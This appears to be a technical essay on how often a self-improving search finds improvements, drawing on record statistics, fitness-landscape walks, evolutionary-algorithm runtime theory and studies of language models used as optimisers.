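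## Why do improvements become rarer, and how long are the waits?

A system that cannot estimate improvement potential can still accept every candidate that scores higher than the current program. The waits are easiest to calculate when all programs share the same proposal distribution, so that a better program makes no better proposals. In this case, improvements become rarer because each one leaves fewer better programs to find.

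### Blind draws from a finite set

Suppose the system draws each proposal uniformly at random from n programs, with repeats allowed, and rank 1 is the program with the highest score. A program at rank r has r − 1 programs above it, so a proposal is an improvement with probability (r − 1)/n, and

mean wait = n ÷ (r − 1)

The table gives the mean wait for 2²⁰ programs, the size of Wang's largest sets.

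| Rank of current program | Better programs | Mean wait in proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 524,289 | 524,288 | 2 |
| 1,025 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 10 | about 105,000 |
| 2 | 1 | about 1.05 million |

Finding the best program takes n proposals on average, or about 1.05 million here, but very few of them are improvements. The search passes through rank r only if that program turns up before all the better ones. This has probability 1/r, because each of the top r programs is equally likely to turn up first. Each improvement replaces one program at rank 2 or below, so the average number of improvements from a random start is

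1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n ≈ ln n − 0.42

For 2²⁰ programs this comes to about 13, or one improvement for every 78,000 proposals.

About half of the 13 improvements arrive in the first thousand proposals. The average time spent at rank r is the probability of passing through that rank multiplied by the mean wait there, which gives n ÷ (r(r − 1)) proposals. Half of the average total time is spent at rank 2, and 90% at ranks 2 to 10. Such a search would produce many improvements early and then almost none, even though the quality of the proposals never changed.

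### Waits when nobody knows what remains

In practice, nobody knows how many programs a coding agent could propose or how the current one ranks among them. The theory of records doesn't require either number. A record is a draw that beats every earlier draw, so it corresponds to an accepted improvement. The basic theory assumes that draws are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

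The chance that draw number n is a record is 1/n, because each of the n draws so far is equally likely to be the highest. Krug's *Records in a changing world* adds up these chances to get an average of about ln n + 0.577 records in n draws, counting the first draw as a record. The average is the same for every continuous distribution, so a million draws produce about 14 records whether high scores are common or rare.

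The same symmetry gives the waiting time. After n draws, the next m draws contain no record only if the best of all n + m draws is among the first n. Therefore

chance that the wait exceeds m = n ÷ (n + m)

The median wait is about n, since the chance is one half when m equals n. One wait in ten exceeds 9n, and one in a hundred exceeds 99n. Krug also shows that records at different draws are independent. The formula therefore holds no matter how recent the last improvement was, so a long run of failures does not mean that an improvement is due.

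The Darwin Gödel Machine processed 80 proposals in about two weeks. If its proposals had been independent draws, the median wait for the next improvement would have been another two weeks, with a one in ten chance of waiting more than 18 weeks and a one in a hundred chance of waiting nearly four years or longer.

### What an infinite mean implies

This waiting time has an infinite mean, although every individual wait is finite. A wait ten times as long is only about ten times less likely, so each tenfold range of waits adds about the same amount to the mean, and there are infinitely many such ranges.

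The mean wait is infinite because we don't know how good the current program is. If we knew that it beat 99% of all possible proposals, the mean wait would be 100. After n draws, the share of possible proposals that would beat it is typically around 1/n, but a lucky find can make that share much smaller. There is about a 1% chance that it is below 1/(100n), in which case the mean wait is more than 100n. Averaging over all possible values of the share gives an infinite mean.

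In a finite set, the mean wait for an improvement is finite at every rank except the first, where no improvement remains. *Finiteness of Record values and Alternative Asymptotic Theory of Records* (2019) shows that, in general, a sequence of records ends only if the distribution has a highest value and that value has positive probability. Blind search in a finite set meets this condition because the best of the n programs has probability 1/n. But as long as n is far larger than the number of draws, the waits are almost the same as they would be if the records never ended.

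The wait has no finite mean, so the average measured in a real experiment depends on when the experiment stops. If we begin counting after 100 draws and give up after M more, the average time spent waiting is about 100 × ln(1 + M/100). A limit of 10,000 draws gives an average of about 460, and a limit of a million gives about 920.

Averaging over a few runs is no more reliable. Among ten runs, the longest wait has a median of about 14n, so this run alone typically adds about 1.4n to the average. About 10% of the time, at least one of the ten waits exceeds 100n, which pushes the average above 10n. The median of the ten waits is much more stable.

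Forecasters can avoid infinite averages by asking how many improvements (records) to expect from a given number of proposals (draws). That average is finite and grows with the logarithm of the number of draws. *Records in stochastic processes* (2012) notes that the number of draws needed to reach a given number of records has no finite average beyond the first record. According to Krug, if the latest record came at draw t, the previous one came at about t/2 on average, but the average time of the next record is infinite.

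### Do waits double?

Evolution by rare mutations resembles this search: the genotype corresponds to the current program, and its fitness to the score. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, asked how many improvements such a process makes. A genotype's neighbours differ from it by one mutation. The landscape is rugged if it has many local optima, which are genotypes fitter than all their neighbours. In their baseline case, each genotype's fitness is random and unrelated to its neighbours' fitness.

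An uphill walk on such a landscape is short because each step to a random fitter neighbour covers, on average, half the remaining distance up the ranking, which also halves the number of fitter neighbours. Kauffman and Levin therefore estimated that a walk takes at most about log₂ D steps on average, where D is the number of neighbours. For a chain of 100 amino acids, which has 1,900 neighbours, that limit is about 11 steps. Neidhart and Krug (2011), in *Adaptive walks and extreme value theory*, cite later calculations that give ln n + 1.1 steps, where n is the number of fitter neighbours at the start, or 8.7 steps if all 1,900 are fitter. A walk that always moves to the fittest neighbour stops after 1.7 steps on average.

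Kauffman and Levin then let many mutations happen at once. Such a long jump lands so far away that the new fitness is unrelated to the old one, even on a landscape where near neighbours have similar fitness. A jump can also reach any genotype, so the search can't get stuck at local optima and amounts to random sampling. From a genotype of median fitness, half of all jumps are improvements, so the first improvement takes about two tries. It lands on average halfway between the current rank and the top, so the next takes about four tries, and the one after that about eight. If waits keep doubling, the number of improvements after G tries is about log₂ G.

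They tested the rule on simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes, trying 50 networks in each generation, and the results followed it closely. On a travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through 100 cities, they found 0.8 improvements per doubling of the number of generations, instead of the rule's 1.

Record theory gives 0.69 improvements each time the number of draws, G, doubles, because the number of records grows as ln G, which is 0.69 × log₂ G. Kauffman and Levin's rule gives one improvement per doubling. Over a million draws, record theory gives about 14 improvements and their rule gives about 20. Kauffman and Levin noted that their rule should slightly overestimate the count, and they suspected a link to record theory.

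The difference arises because their calculation replaces each step with the average step. Suppose one improvement leaves 10% of the better programs still to find, and the next leaves 90% of those. Together they leave 9%, so the mean wait grows about elevenfold. If each had left the average of 50%, then 25% would remain and the mean wait would grow only fourfold.

In general, each improvement multiplies the share of better programs by a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. This number averages 1/2, which explains the doubling. Over many improvements, however, the numbers multiply, so the growth of the waits depends on the average of their logarithms. That average is −1, so over a long run the wait typically grows by a factor of e, about 2.72, per improvement. After ten improvements, the median growth is about 16,000-fold, whereas ten doublings would give 1,024-fold.

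### How large the gains are

The distribution of scores affects the values of the records but not how many there are (*Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory*, 2011). The size of the gains depends on how quickly high scores become rare, which is described by the upper tail of the distribution. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in large samples, distinguishes three main classes of tail. The table gives an example of each, with the average best score after 10, 1,000 and a million independent draws.

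| Tail | Example | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Average gain at an improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | all scores from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | half the remaining distance to 1 |
| Exponential | chance of a score above x is e⁻ˣ | 2.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | always 1 |
| Power law | chance of a score above x is 1/x², for x of at least 1 | 5.7 | 56 | 1,772 | equal to the current score |

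With a bounded tail, each improvement takes longer and adds less than the one before. With an exponential tail, improvements stay the same size, so the best score grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, rising by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in draws. With a power-law tail, an improvement doubles the score on average, so late improvements add far more than early ones.

Even the power-law tail does not produce exponential growth over time if the system makes proposals at a constant rate. In this class, the chance of a score above x falls as 1/x^μ, and the best of N draws grows as N^(1/μ), according to Neidhart and Krug's formula. In the table μ is 2, so the best score grows with the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many draws. Growth at a steady percentage per week would need another cause, such as better proposals or more of them each week.

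The measured tail also depends on which score is used. The share of benchmark tasks that an agent solves cannot exceed 100%, so gains on that scale must eventually shrink. The same agents might show steady or growing gains on a scale with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks they can complete. A flattening benchmark curve is therefore not enough to show that improvements are running out.

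Tails can also affect the number of improvements if the search favours large ones. In evolution, a mutation with a greater advantage is more likely to spread. Neidhart and Krug find that uphill walks then take about β × ln n steps, plus a constant, where β is 2/3 for the uniform distribution in the table, 1/2 for the exponential and 1/3 for the power law. Walks are shorter with heavier tails because a few large steps replace many small ones. Their simulations, with 4,000 neighbours and 1,000 runs for each starting rank, agree with the formula.

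### Learning curves from random search

In manufacturing, the cost of making one unit often falls as a power of the total number made, so each doubling of the total cuts the cost by the same percentage. *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) explains this learning curve as the result of random search. The manufacturer tries techniques drawn at random from a fixed population and switches to a new one only if it is cheaper.

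*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) sets out the simplest version, in which all costs between 0 and 1 are equally likely. At a current cost of c, an attempt succeeds with probability c and then reduces the cost by c/2 on average. The average reduction per attempt is therefore

c × c/2 = c²/2

A cost that falls at this rate is about 2/t after t attempts, so doubling the number of attempts halves it. Each success cuts the cost by the same average percentage, but the chance of success falls in proportion to the cost. If only one of these held, the curve would have a different shape; for example, if successes came at a steady rate, the cost would fall exponentially.

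The lowest of t uniform costs averages exactly 1/(t + 1), about half of what the simple calculation gives. That calculation follows the average cost from attempt to attempt, just as Kauffman and Levin followed the average rank. But costs vary widely between runs, so the average of c² is about twice the square of the average cost. Ignoring this variation changes the constant but not the power of t.

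The power depends on how costs are distributed. If the share of techniques cheaper than c is proportional to cᵏ for small c, the lowest cost found after t attempts falls as t^(−1/k). With k = 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by about 21%. When k is higher, very cheap techniques are scarcer, so the cost falls more slowly. If costs have a lower limit above zero, the same power law describes the gap between the lowest cost found and that limit.

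Muth's theory also fits three irregularities in cost records: costs fall more slowly at first than the power law implies, they fall unevenly, and eventually they stop falling. It doesn't assume that anyone becomes better at looking for techniques. Blind search can produce an orderly curve of improvement, so such a curve is poor evidence that a system has learned to improve itself.

However, a manufacturer's techniques do not form a fixed population. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) argues that Muth's model and its successors leave out the exchange between science and technology. In an older economic model, *Stochastic model of applied research* (1976), applied research searches within a distribution, while basic research raises the distribution's mean or finds new distributions to search.

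Krug's review shows that if the average draw improves by the same amount each time, the chance that the nth draw is a record settles at a constant level instead of falling as 1/n. For a Gumbel distribution with a spread of b and an improvement of c per draw, that level is 1 − e^(−c/b). If the average rises by a tenth of the spread with each draw, about 9.5% of draws are records in the long run.

Records can also keep occurring if the number of draws grows each round. If each round makes twice as many proposals as the last, half of all rounds eventually produce a record, but the amount of testing also doubles every round. Krug reports an attempt to explain the frequency of Olympic records by population growth of about 8% between Games. By the same formula, that growth would produce a record at only about 7% of Games, fewer than observed.

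### Searches guided by language models

A language model that sees earlier candidates and their scores can shift its proposals towards better ones. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how 15 models did this on eight tasks. The tasks were to find short tours of 30 and 60 cities, write prompts for summarising and simplifying text, find equations for two oscillating systems, and write rules for packing items into bins on two datasets. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the leading models of 2026. The models did not change during the searches, so they were not self-improving systems, but each search used the same loop of proposing, testing and keeping candidates.

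For each task, all models started with the same pool of candidates. In each round, the search picked parents from the best fifth of the pool, favouring higher scores, then showed them to the model and asked for something better. It usually collected ten new candidates per round and ran for 30 rounds. Two runs for every combination of model and task produced about 72,000 candidates by the paper's count and cost around $500 in total.

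Zhang and colleagues call a round a breakthrough if it improves on the best score so far, however slightly. They compared the share of breakthrough rounds with two other possible predictors of the final score. One was the model's unaided skill, measured by its best answer in 12 attempts without feedback. The other was novelty, the distance between a candidate and its nearest predecessor. The table gives the change in the final score, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in each predictor.

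| Predictor | Change in final score | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.03 (not statistically significant) | 0.1% |
| Unaided skill | 0.32 | 10.3% |
| Breakthrough rate | 0.45 | 19.8% |
| Unaided skill and breakthrough rate together | 0.23 and 0.39 | 24.6% |

The successful searches made frequent small gains, while the weaker ones made occasional breakthroughs and then stalled. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 42.8 unaided, on a scale normalised to 100, and GPT-4o averaged 53.3. By the last round, Mistral's model had reached 81.6, the highest of all 15 models, and GPT-4o had reached 77.4. DeepSeek-V3 led after the first round with 56.9 but finished at 75.3.

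If a search's candidates were independent draws, the number of improvements would not predict its final score. Shuffling the draws changes how many of them improve on the previous best but leaves the final best score the same. A correlation between the number of improvements and the final score therefore suggests that the draws are not independent. It isn't proof, because a model whose candidates rarely beat the shared starting pool would have both few improvements and a low final score.

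Better evidence comes from comparing candidates with their own parents. The share of a model's valid candidates that beat the parents in the prompt predicted its final score more strongly (coefficient 0.53) than its unaided skill did. Zhang and colleagues also replaced some of a strong model's proposals with those of a model that had similar unaided skill but improved on its parents less often. On the 60-city tours and one of the bin-packing datasets, final scores fell steadily as the replacement model's share increased. The effect on prompts for summarising was smaller and less consistent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement models may have differed in other ways too.

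The strong models also kept their later candidates close to successful ones. Novel candidates were associated with more breakthroughs only when the candidates in a round were close together. Kauffman and Levin had seen a similar pattern in their simulations. Changing one element at a time brought rapid progress that stopped after about 60 steps, while changing two or three at a time kept the search going. Larger changes slowed the search because they didn't make use of the fact that good solutions tend to be near other good ones.

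Breakthroughs became rarer even when new candidates depended on earlier ones. In a statistical model of when breakthroughs occurred, the round number had the largest effect, with a coefficient of −0.25, so most breakthroughs came early. A straight-line trend over 30 rounds is not enough to tell whether the rate fell as 1/n, as it does for independent draws, or more slowly.

Independent draws from a language model can compete with more elaborate searches. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, spent $20 per method on each of nine mathematical problems. Their simplest method was to sample programs independently from Gemini 2.5 Pro and keep the best, which is the process record theory describes. It beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system that rewrites earlier programs, on two problems and tied on two. A method that also showed the model some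 earlier working programs, chosen without regard to score, beat ShinkaEvolve on four and tied on two. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, however, and because waits vary so much, a single run can be unusually lucky or unlucky.

On one of the tied problems, the uncertainty inequality, all three methods improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem to make it easier to optimise and to let the programs search a larger class of functions. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement more than ten times as large as the first.

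## How do the structure of the problem and the choice of proposals change the search time?

Gideoni and colleagues found that reformulating one problem helped their searches far more than any change of search method did. Such differences are easiest to calculate for evolutionary algorithms, which change candidates at random and keep the better ones, because theorists have studied these algorithms on artificial problems with very simple scores.

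### One algorithm and three scores

The simplest of these methods is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one current candidate and makes one proposal per step. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and the first is random. At each step, the algorithm copies the current string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the current string with the copy if the copy scores at least as high. On average one bit flips, but any number can, so the algorithm can propose any string from any other. The probability of proposing one string from another is fixed, so the search is a Markov chain like Wang's, with 2ⁿ programs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for n = 100.

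The score called OneMax is the number of correct bits. We can bound the search time by the fitness-level method, which adds up the expected waits at each level of the score. If m bits are wrong, the search improves whenever it flips exactly one of them and nothing else, so

chance of improvement ≥ (m/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ m/(en)

The wait with m wrong bits is therefore at most en/m. The search passes through each value of m at most once, which gives

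expected time ≤ en × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n) ≈ en × (ln n + 0.58)

For n = 100 the bound is 1,410 proposals. The true average is lower because a random string already has about half its bits right, and because some proposals correct more than one bit. Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm*, calculate it as e n ln n − 1.89n, plus smaller terms, or about 1,070. Their paper omits the minus sign before the second constant, which would give 1,447, more than the bound allows. *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis* (2019) gives the correct sign. Correcting the last ten wrong bits takes about 70% of the time, and the last one alone takes about 270 proposals.

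LeadingOnes counts the correct bits before the first wrong one, and the average search time is about 0.86n². With i leading bits correct, the algorithm must flip the next bit and leave those i alone, which has probability (1/n) × (1 − 1/n)ⁱ. Adding up the expected waits for every i gives about 1.72n², but *Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates with Provably Optimal Success Rules* (2019) points out that the search visits each value of i with probability only 1/2, which halves the total. The bits after the first wrong one have had no effect on the score, so each is still equally likely to be right or wrong, and half the time the next bit is already correct when the search reaches it.

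The third score is 1 for a single hidden target and 0 for every other string. Until the algorithm finds the target, every string it tries scores 0, so it accepts every proposal. It starts at a random string and flips bits without preference, so at any step it is equally likely to be at any string. The chance that it has found the target within t proposals is at most (t + 1)/2ⁿ, so the average search takes at least about 2ⁿ/2 proposals. At a billion proposals per second, an average search for a 100-bit target would take at least about 20 trillion years.

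| Score | What earns credit | Expected proposals | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | each correct bit | about e n ln n | 1,070 |
| LeadingOnes | correct bits, in order | about 0.86n² | 8,570 |
| Hidden target | only the complete string | order 2ⁿ | order 10³⁰ |

All three rows use the same strings and proposal distributions and differ only in the score. If N is the number of strings, the search time grows only slightly faster than log N on OneMax, as (log N)² on LeadingOnes, and as N on the hidden target. OneMax comes close to the logarithmic growth of Wang's searches, but with a score that one can measure for each string separately. The search is this fast because each bit contributes to the score independently. LeadingOnes is more like the line of programs described earlier, where each improvement depends on the one before.

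A score can also make the search much slower than checking every string. If it leads the search to the exact opposite of the target, only a proposal that flips all n bits will succeed, and its probability is 1/nⁿ. Hwang and colleagues cite scores built by Droste and colleagues on which the algorithm takes time of order nⁿ, which is 10²⁰⁰ for 100 bits.

Search can be slow even when the score always points the right way, because the path to the best string may be too long. In long-path problems, each string is an easy step from the one before, but the path may contain exponentially many strings. If a shortcut requires flipping k particular bits at once, the expected time is at most of order nᵏ⁺¹/k. This is acceptable for small k because the algorithm takes shortcuts. When k is about √n, shortcuts are too rare to help and the time is exponential.

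### Does averaging over all problems settle the matter?

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates, provided they never test the same candidate twice. For example, there are 16 possible pass/fail tests on the four two-bit strings. If a search finds that 00 and 01 pass, four of these tests remain possible, and the string 10 passes two of them. The earlier results don't help predict the next one, so no method of choosing the next string has an advantage.

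Hardly any of the scores in this average could occur in practice. A table recording whether each 100-bit string passes would need 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits. A test suite stored in a gigabyte has about 8 × 10⁹ bits, so all such suites together can express only a tiny fraction of the possible tables. We can therefore learn little from the average about the scores people use.

This counting argument doesn't show that real scores are helpful. A password check is a very short program, and it produces a hidden-target problem. A search by small changes can be fast only if candidates that resemble good ones tend to be good themselves, and this has to be checked for each kind of problem. The biologist Claus Wilke makes this point about evolution in *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014). He argues that biological fitness landscapes tend to be smooth enough for natural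 selection to work, and that models can be built to give almost any search time, so only observation can show which of them apply.

### How long does it take to find something new?

Wilke was responding to *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), in which Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues ask how long evolution takes to find a gene with a new function. They model a gene as a sequence of L letters from an alphabet of four. The target is a large region containing every sequence that differs from a central sequence in at most a given fraction of its positions. Outside the region, all sequences have the same fitness, so the population drifts at random, one mutation at a time.

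Suppose the current sequence differs from the centre in d positions. A random mutation hits one of these with probability d/L, and then has a one in three chance of choosing the right letter. If it hits one of the matching positions, it always does damage. So

chance of moving closer = d/(3L)

chance of moving away = 1 − d/L

A mutation is equally likely to lead closer or away when d, the number of wrong positions, is three quarters of the sequence length L, which is also the typical distance of a random sequence. At smaller distances, mutation tends to push the population away again. With half the positions wrong, a mutation is three times as likely to lead away as to lead closer. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected discovery time grows exponentially with L if the target region doesn't extend to the three-quarters distance, and only polynomially if it does. Pavlogiannis's lecture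 slides, *Time scales of evolutionary trajectories w.r.t sequence length*, reduce the proof to a walk along a line. The walk takes exponential time if each step is more likely to lead away from the goal by a constant margin, and at most order L² if no step is more likely to lead away than closer.

Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters, roughly the average in bacteria, and every sequence that matches the centre in at least half its positions counts as a success. Only about one sequence in 10⁶⁴ qualifies. Bacteria have existed for some 3.5 billion years, or about 9 × 10¹³ generations of 20 minutes. A population that started from a random sequence and changed one letter per generation would have almost no chance of success in that time. Running 10¹⁸ such populations side by side would raise the chance only to about one in 10³². Chatterjee and colleagues prove more generally that if a single search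 takes exponential time from a distant start, polynomially many independent searches won't succeed in polynomial time either.

Starting near the target doesn't shorten the average, because most searches drift off before they reach it. What does help is to start near it again and again. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that gene duplication or rearrangement could provide a steady supply of sequences only k mutations from the target, and they call this the regeneration process. Take the hardest case, where the target is a single sequence. The chance that the next k mutations correct all k errors is

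k! ÷ (3L)ᵏ

With L = 1,000, success takes on average 3,000 fresh starts if k is 1, 4.5 million if k is 2, and 4.5 billion if k is 3. The number rises steeply with k, but for any fixed k both it and the search time are polynomial in L, even though nearly every attempt fails.

Wilke objects that the process assumes what it is supposed to explain, since the new sequences have to arise close to the target. He sums up the paper as saying that evolution succeeds on landscapes "structured such that evolution can succeed". He also cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since the split from chimpanzees, which is hard to reconcile with exponential waits. Chatterjee and colleagues would reply that regeneration accounts for such cases. Who is right depends on how far apart useful sequences are, and neither side's argument includes a measurement of that distance. Still,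 the mathematics shows that each extra unit of distance requires about a thousand times as many attempts in this example.

An acceptance test that rejects ties has much the same effect as regeneration, because the search stays where it was after a failed proposal. Suppose the (1+1) algorithm is three bits from a hidden target of 100 bits. It will probably drift away and take astronomically long if it accepts ties. If it accepts only improvements, each proposal has the same small chance of flipping exactly those three bits, and the search takes 2.7 million proposals on average. But rejecting ties helps only near the target. About 50 bits are wrong at a random start, and waiting for all of them to flip together takes about 10¹⁰⁰ proposals. A self-improving system that stores its old versions can combine the two approaches, exploring from some programs while returning to a promising one as often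 as necessary.

Partial credit makes a much larger difference than either rule. With five of 100 bits wrong, a search that gets credit for each correction needs at most about 620 proposals. If only the complete correction counts, the wait is about 26 billion proposals. Partial credit lets the search make the changes one at a time, so the total wait is the sum of the waits for each change. When all the changes must happen in the same proposal, their small probabilities multiply.

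### Constant factors: when only one change will help

So far the proposals have followed the same rule throughout the search. On LeadingOnes, a search can do better by flipping more bits early on, when there are few correct leading bits to damage. If it flips each bit with probability p and i leading bits are correct, an improvement has probability

p × (1 − p)ⁱ

This is highest when p = 1/(i + 1). The rate therefore falls as the score rises.

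| Mutation rate | Expected proposals | For n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.86n² | 8,570 |
| 1.59/n, the best fixed rate | 0.77n² | 7,720 |
| 1/(i + 1) | 0.68n² | 6,800 |

*Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) gives these growth rates and states that no other rate based on the score does better. Compared with a rate of 1/n, the best fixed rate saves about 10% and the changing rate about 21%. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the saving from the best fixed rate as 16%, which does not fit the formula.

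The system can adjust its mutation rate without using i or the formula. At the ideal rate, a proposal leaves the leading bits unchanged with probability close to 1/e, or 37%. The system can therefore raise the rate when more than 37% of recent proposals scored at least as well as the current string, and lower it when fewer did. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) reports that such a rule achieves the best possible expected time for large n.

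Adjusting the rate cannot do more than this on LeadingOnes. At every level, exactly one bit raises the score, and random flipping is no more likely to pick that bit than any other. The wait at level i is therefore of order i even at the ideal rate, and the waits add up to order n². *Towards a Theory-Guided Benchmarking Suite for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) cites a proof that the n² remains for a wider class of algorithms, which make a fixed number of mutants per round and may change the mutation rate freely.

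### A logarithmic factor: combining mutants with their parent

OneMax leaves more room for a faster search because many different flips help. The (1+1) algorithm gets little benefit from this late in the search. When few bits are wrong, it must flip one of them without flipping any correct bits, so it has to keep the number of flips small.

The (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm first looks for a useful bit flip, then repairs the damage from the other flips. In each round, it makes λ mutants of the parent, all with the same number of flipped bits, usually about λ. It then mixes the best mutant with the parent λ times, taking each bit from the mutant with probability 1/λ and otherwise from the parent. The best mixture replaces the parent if it scores at least as high.

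*The (1+λ) Evolutionary Algorithm with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rate* (2017) gives the recommended setting as λ of order √(n/d), where d is the number of wrong bits. A rough calculation shows why. Each mutant corrects a wrong bit with probability about λd/n, so the λ mutants together make about λ²d/n corrections, which is 1 at this setting. Because all mutants have the same number of flips, one that corrected a bit scores higher than those that didn't. A mixture then keeps the correction and drops all the harmful flips with probability about 1/(eλ), so there is a fair chance that at least one of λ mixtures does so.

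A round uses 2λ proposals and succeeds with roughly constant probability, so each correction takes on the order of √(n/d) proposals. Adding this up from d = n down to d = 1 gives about 2n times a constant, so the total grows as n, compared with n ln n for the (1+1) algorithm. When only one bit out of 100 is still wrong, λ is 10, and the wait is of order √n instead of n.

A self-adjusting version does not need d as an input. It lowers λ after a success and raises it after a failure, which keeps λ near the right value, and its time also grows in proportion to n. It is thus faster than the (1+1) algorithm by a factor of order ln n. On small problems, the constants can easily outweigh this gain, since ln 100 is only 4.6.

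### Larger factors: when the search must jump

Jump functions put a gap in front of the target. The score is like OneMax until k wrong bits remain, but any string closer than that, except the target itself, scores worse than all the strings outside the gap. The search climbs quickly to the edge and then has to flip all k remaining bits in one proposal. At rate p this has probability

pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

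which is highest at p = k/n. The last wait dominates the total, so, as *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* notes, it alone determines the best rate.

In practice the size of the gap is unknown. Heavy-tailed mutation draws a new rate for each proposal, usually low but occasionally very high. The table applies the formula to n = 100. In the last column, the rate is a/n, where a is a whole number from 1 to 50 chosen with probability proportional to 1/a^1.5.

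| Gap k | Wait at rate 1/n | Wait at rate k/n | Wait at heavy-tailed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 million | 0.71 million | 1.7 million |
| 5 | 26 billion | 0.42 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 10 | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

For a gap of 10, the heavy-tailed rule is about nine times slower than the ideal rate and 200,000 times faster than the usual one. It makes many proposals at rates that are wrong for the problem, but this slows the search much less than always using a rate that is far too low.

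The ideal rate shortens the search by a factor of roughly e × (k/e)ᵏ, which grows very fast with the gap but hardly at all with n. Changing how many bits to flip therefore makes wide gaps much faster to cross. But the search still has to hit the right bits by chance, so for a gap of fixed size the time remains of order nᵏ whichever rate it uses.

### From exponential to polynomial: using what earlier tests revealed

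A search can do better still if it uses earlier scores to work out which bits to change. In LeadingOnes, for example, if the order of the bits is known, a score of i means that bit i + 1 is wrong, so at most 100 corrections finish the task. If the order is hidden, the search can find the next important position by flipping half of the possible positions, seeing whether the score changes, and repeating with the half that contains that position. This takes at most seven tests for each of 100 positions, or about 700 in all, compared with 6,800 for the best mutation rate. Lehre (2026) notes in *Agentic Algorithm Design* that the optimal method for OneMax needs only on the order of n/log n tests. The method scores a set of random strings and deduces the target from the results.

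Lehre asked language models to design such methods and to prove their running times in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The models design the whole search rather than supply individual mutations. His system divides the work into stages and rejects designs that fail certain formal conditions, for example because they ignore the scores. Of 15 runs with leading models, 12 produced a checked bound on the running time. On LeadingOnes, a model arrived at a mutation rate of 1/(i + 2), which is almost ideal.

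Lehre proves that the (1+1) algorithm takes exponential expected time on a new problem called CycleUncover. For even n, the n bits represent points arranged on a cycle in a hidden order. A string scores one for each point it selects, plus a bonus of n if no two selected points are neighbours, so the best string selects every second point. A random string nearly always selects some neighbours, so it gets no bonus and can raise its score by selecting more points. The algorithm therefore tends to move towards the string that selects every point. From there, it can reach the bonus only by dropping at least half the points at once.

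Claude Fable 5.1 designed an algorithm that first tests points in pairs. The score shows whether a pair are neighbours, so the algorithm starts at one point, finds a neighbour, and continues around the cycle. Finding each new neighbour takes order n tests, so the whole cycle takes order n². Finally, the algorithm selects alternate points. When Lehre asked the same model for an algorithm and proof in one step, it produced random search. The successful design also depended on the model knowing the problem's definition, which let it work out what testing a pair would reveal. A system that knows only that higher scores are better would have no reason to test pairs.

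Storing earlier candidates can bring an equally large gain. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) analyses searches that can generate new candidates, alter one, or combine several, as systems built on language models do. In one of its problems, the target is a hidden string of n bits, and only the target scores. But each new candidate comes with a clue about whether the number of positions where it and the target both have a 1 is odd or even. Combining two candidates gives a third, also with a valid clue. About 2n new candidates almost certainly provide enough clues to work out the target, and at most n − 1 combinations then produce it, so a 100-bit target takes about 300 proposals.

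This works only if the search can keep enough candidates. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that any method that can store w candidates needs on the order of w + 2ⁿ⁻ʷ proposals. If n is 100, a method that stores 80 candidates needs on the order of a million proposals, and one that stores 50 needs on the order of 10¹⁵. A method that stores only one is hardly better than guessing. Keeping only the current best program can therefore turn a short search into an exponential one, although this problem is extreme because each clue is useless without the others.

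### Proposals that start from a better level

Brandenberger and colleagues also examine what happens when the quality of a proposal depends on its parent. A candidate's score can be any number, and new candidates have normally distributed scores with mean 0. Altering a candidate with score x gives one with score

μx + σZ

where Z is a standard normal random number, σ is the size of the random variation, and μ is the share of the parent's score that its offspring inherit on average. If combining candidates offers no further advantage, the growth of the best expected score depends on μ.

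| Inheritance | Best score after a budget of B proposals |
|---|---|
| μ below 1 | grows as √(ln B) |
| μ equal to 1 | grows in proportion to B |
| μ above 1 | grows exponentially with B |

When μ is below 1, a good candidate's offspring score lower than it does on average, and the gap grows with the candidate's score. Progress then depends on lucky draws, so squaring the budget raises the best score by only about 41%. When μ is 1, offspring are as good as their parent on average, and keeping the better of the two yields a steady gain. When μ is above 1, each generation improves in proportion to its score even without luck.

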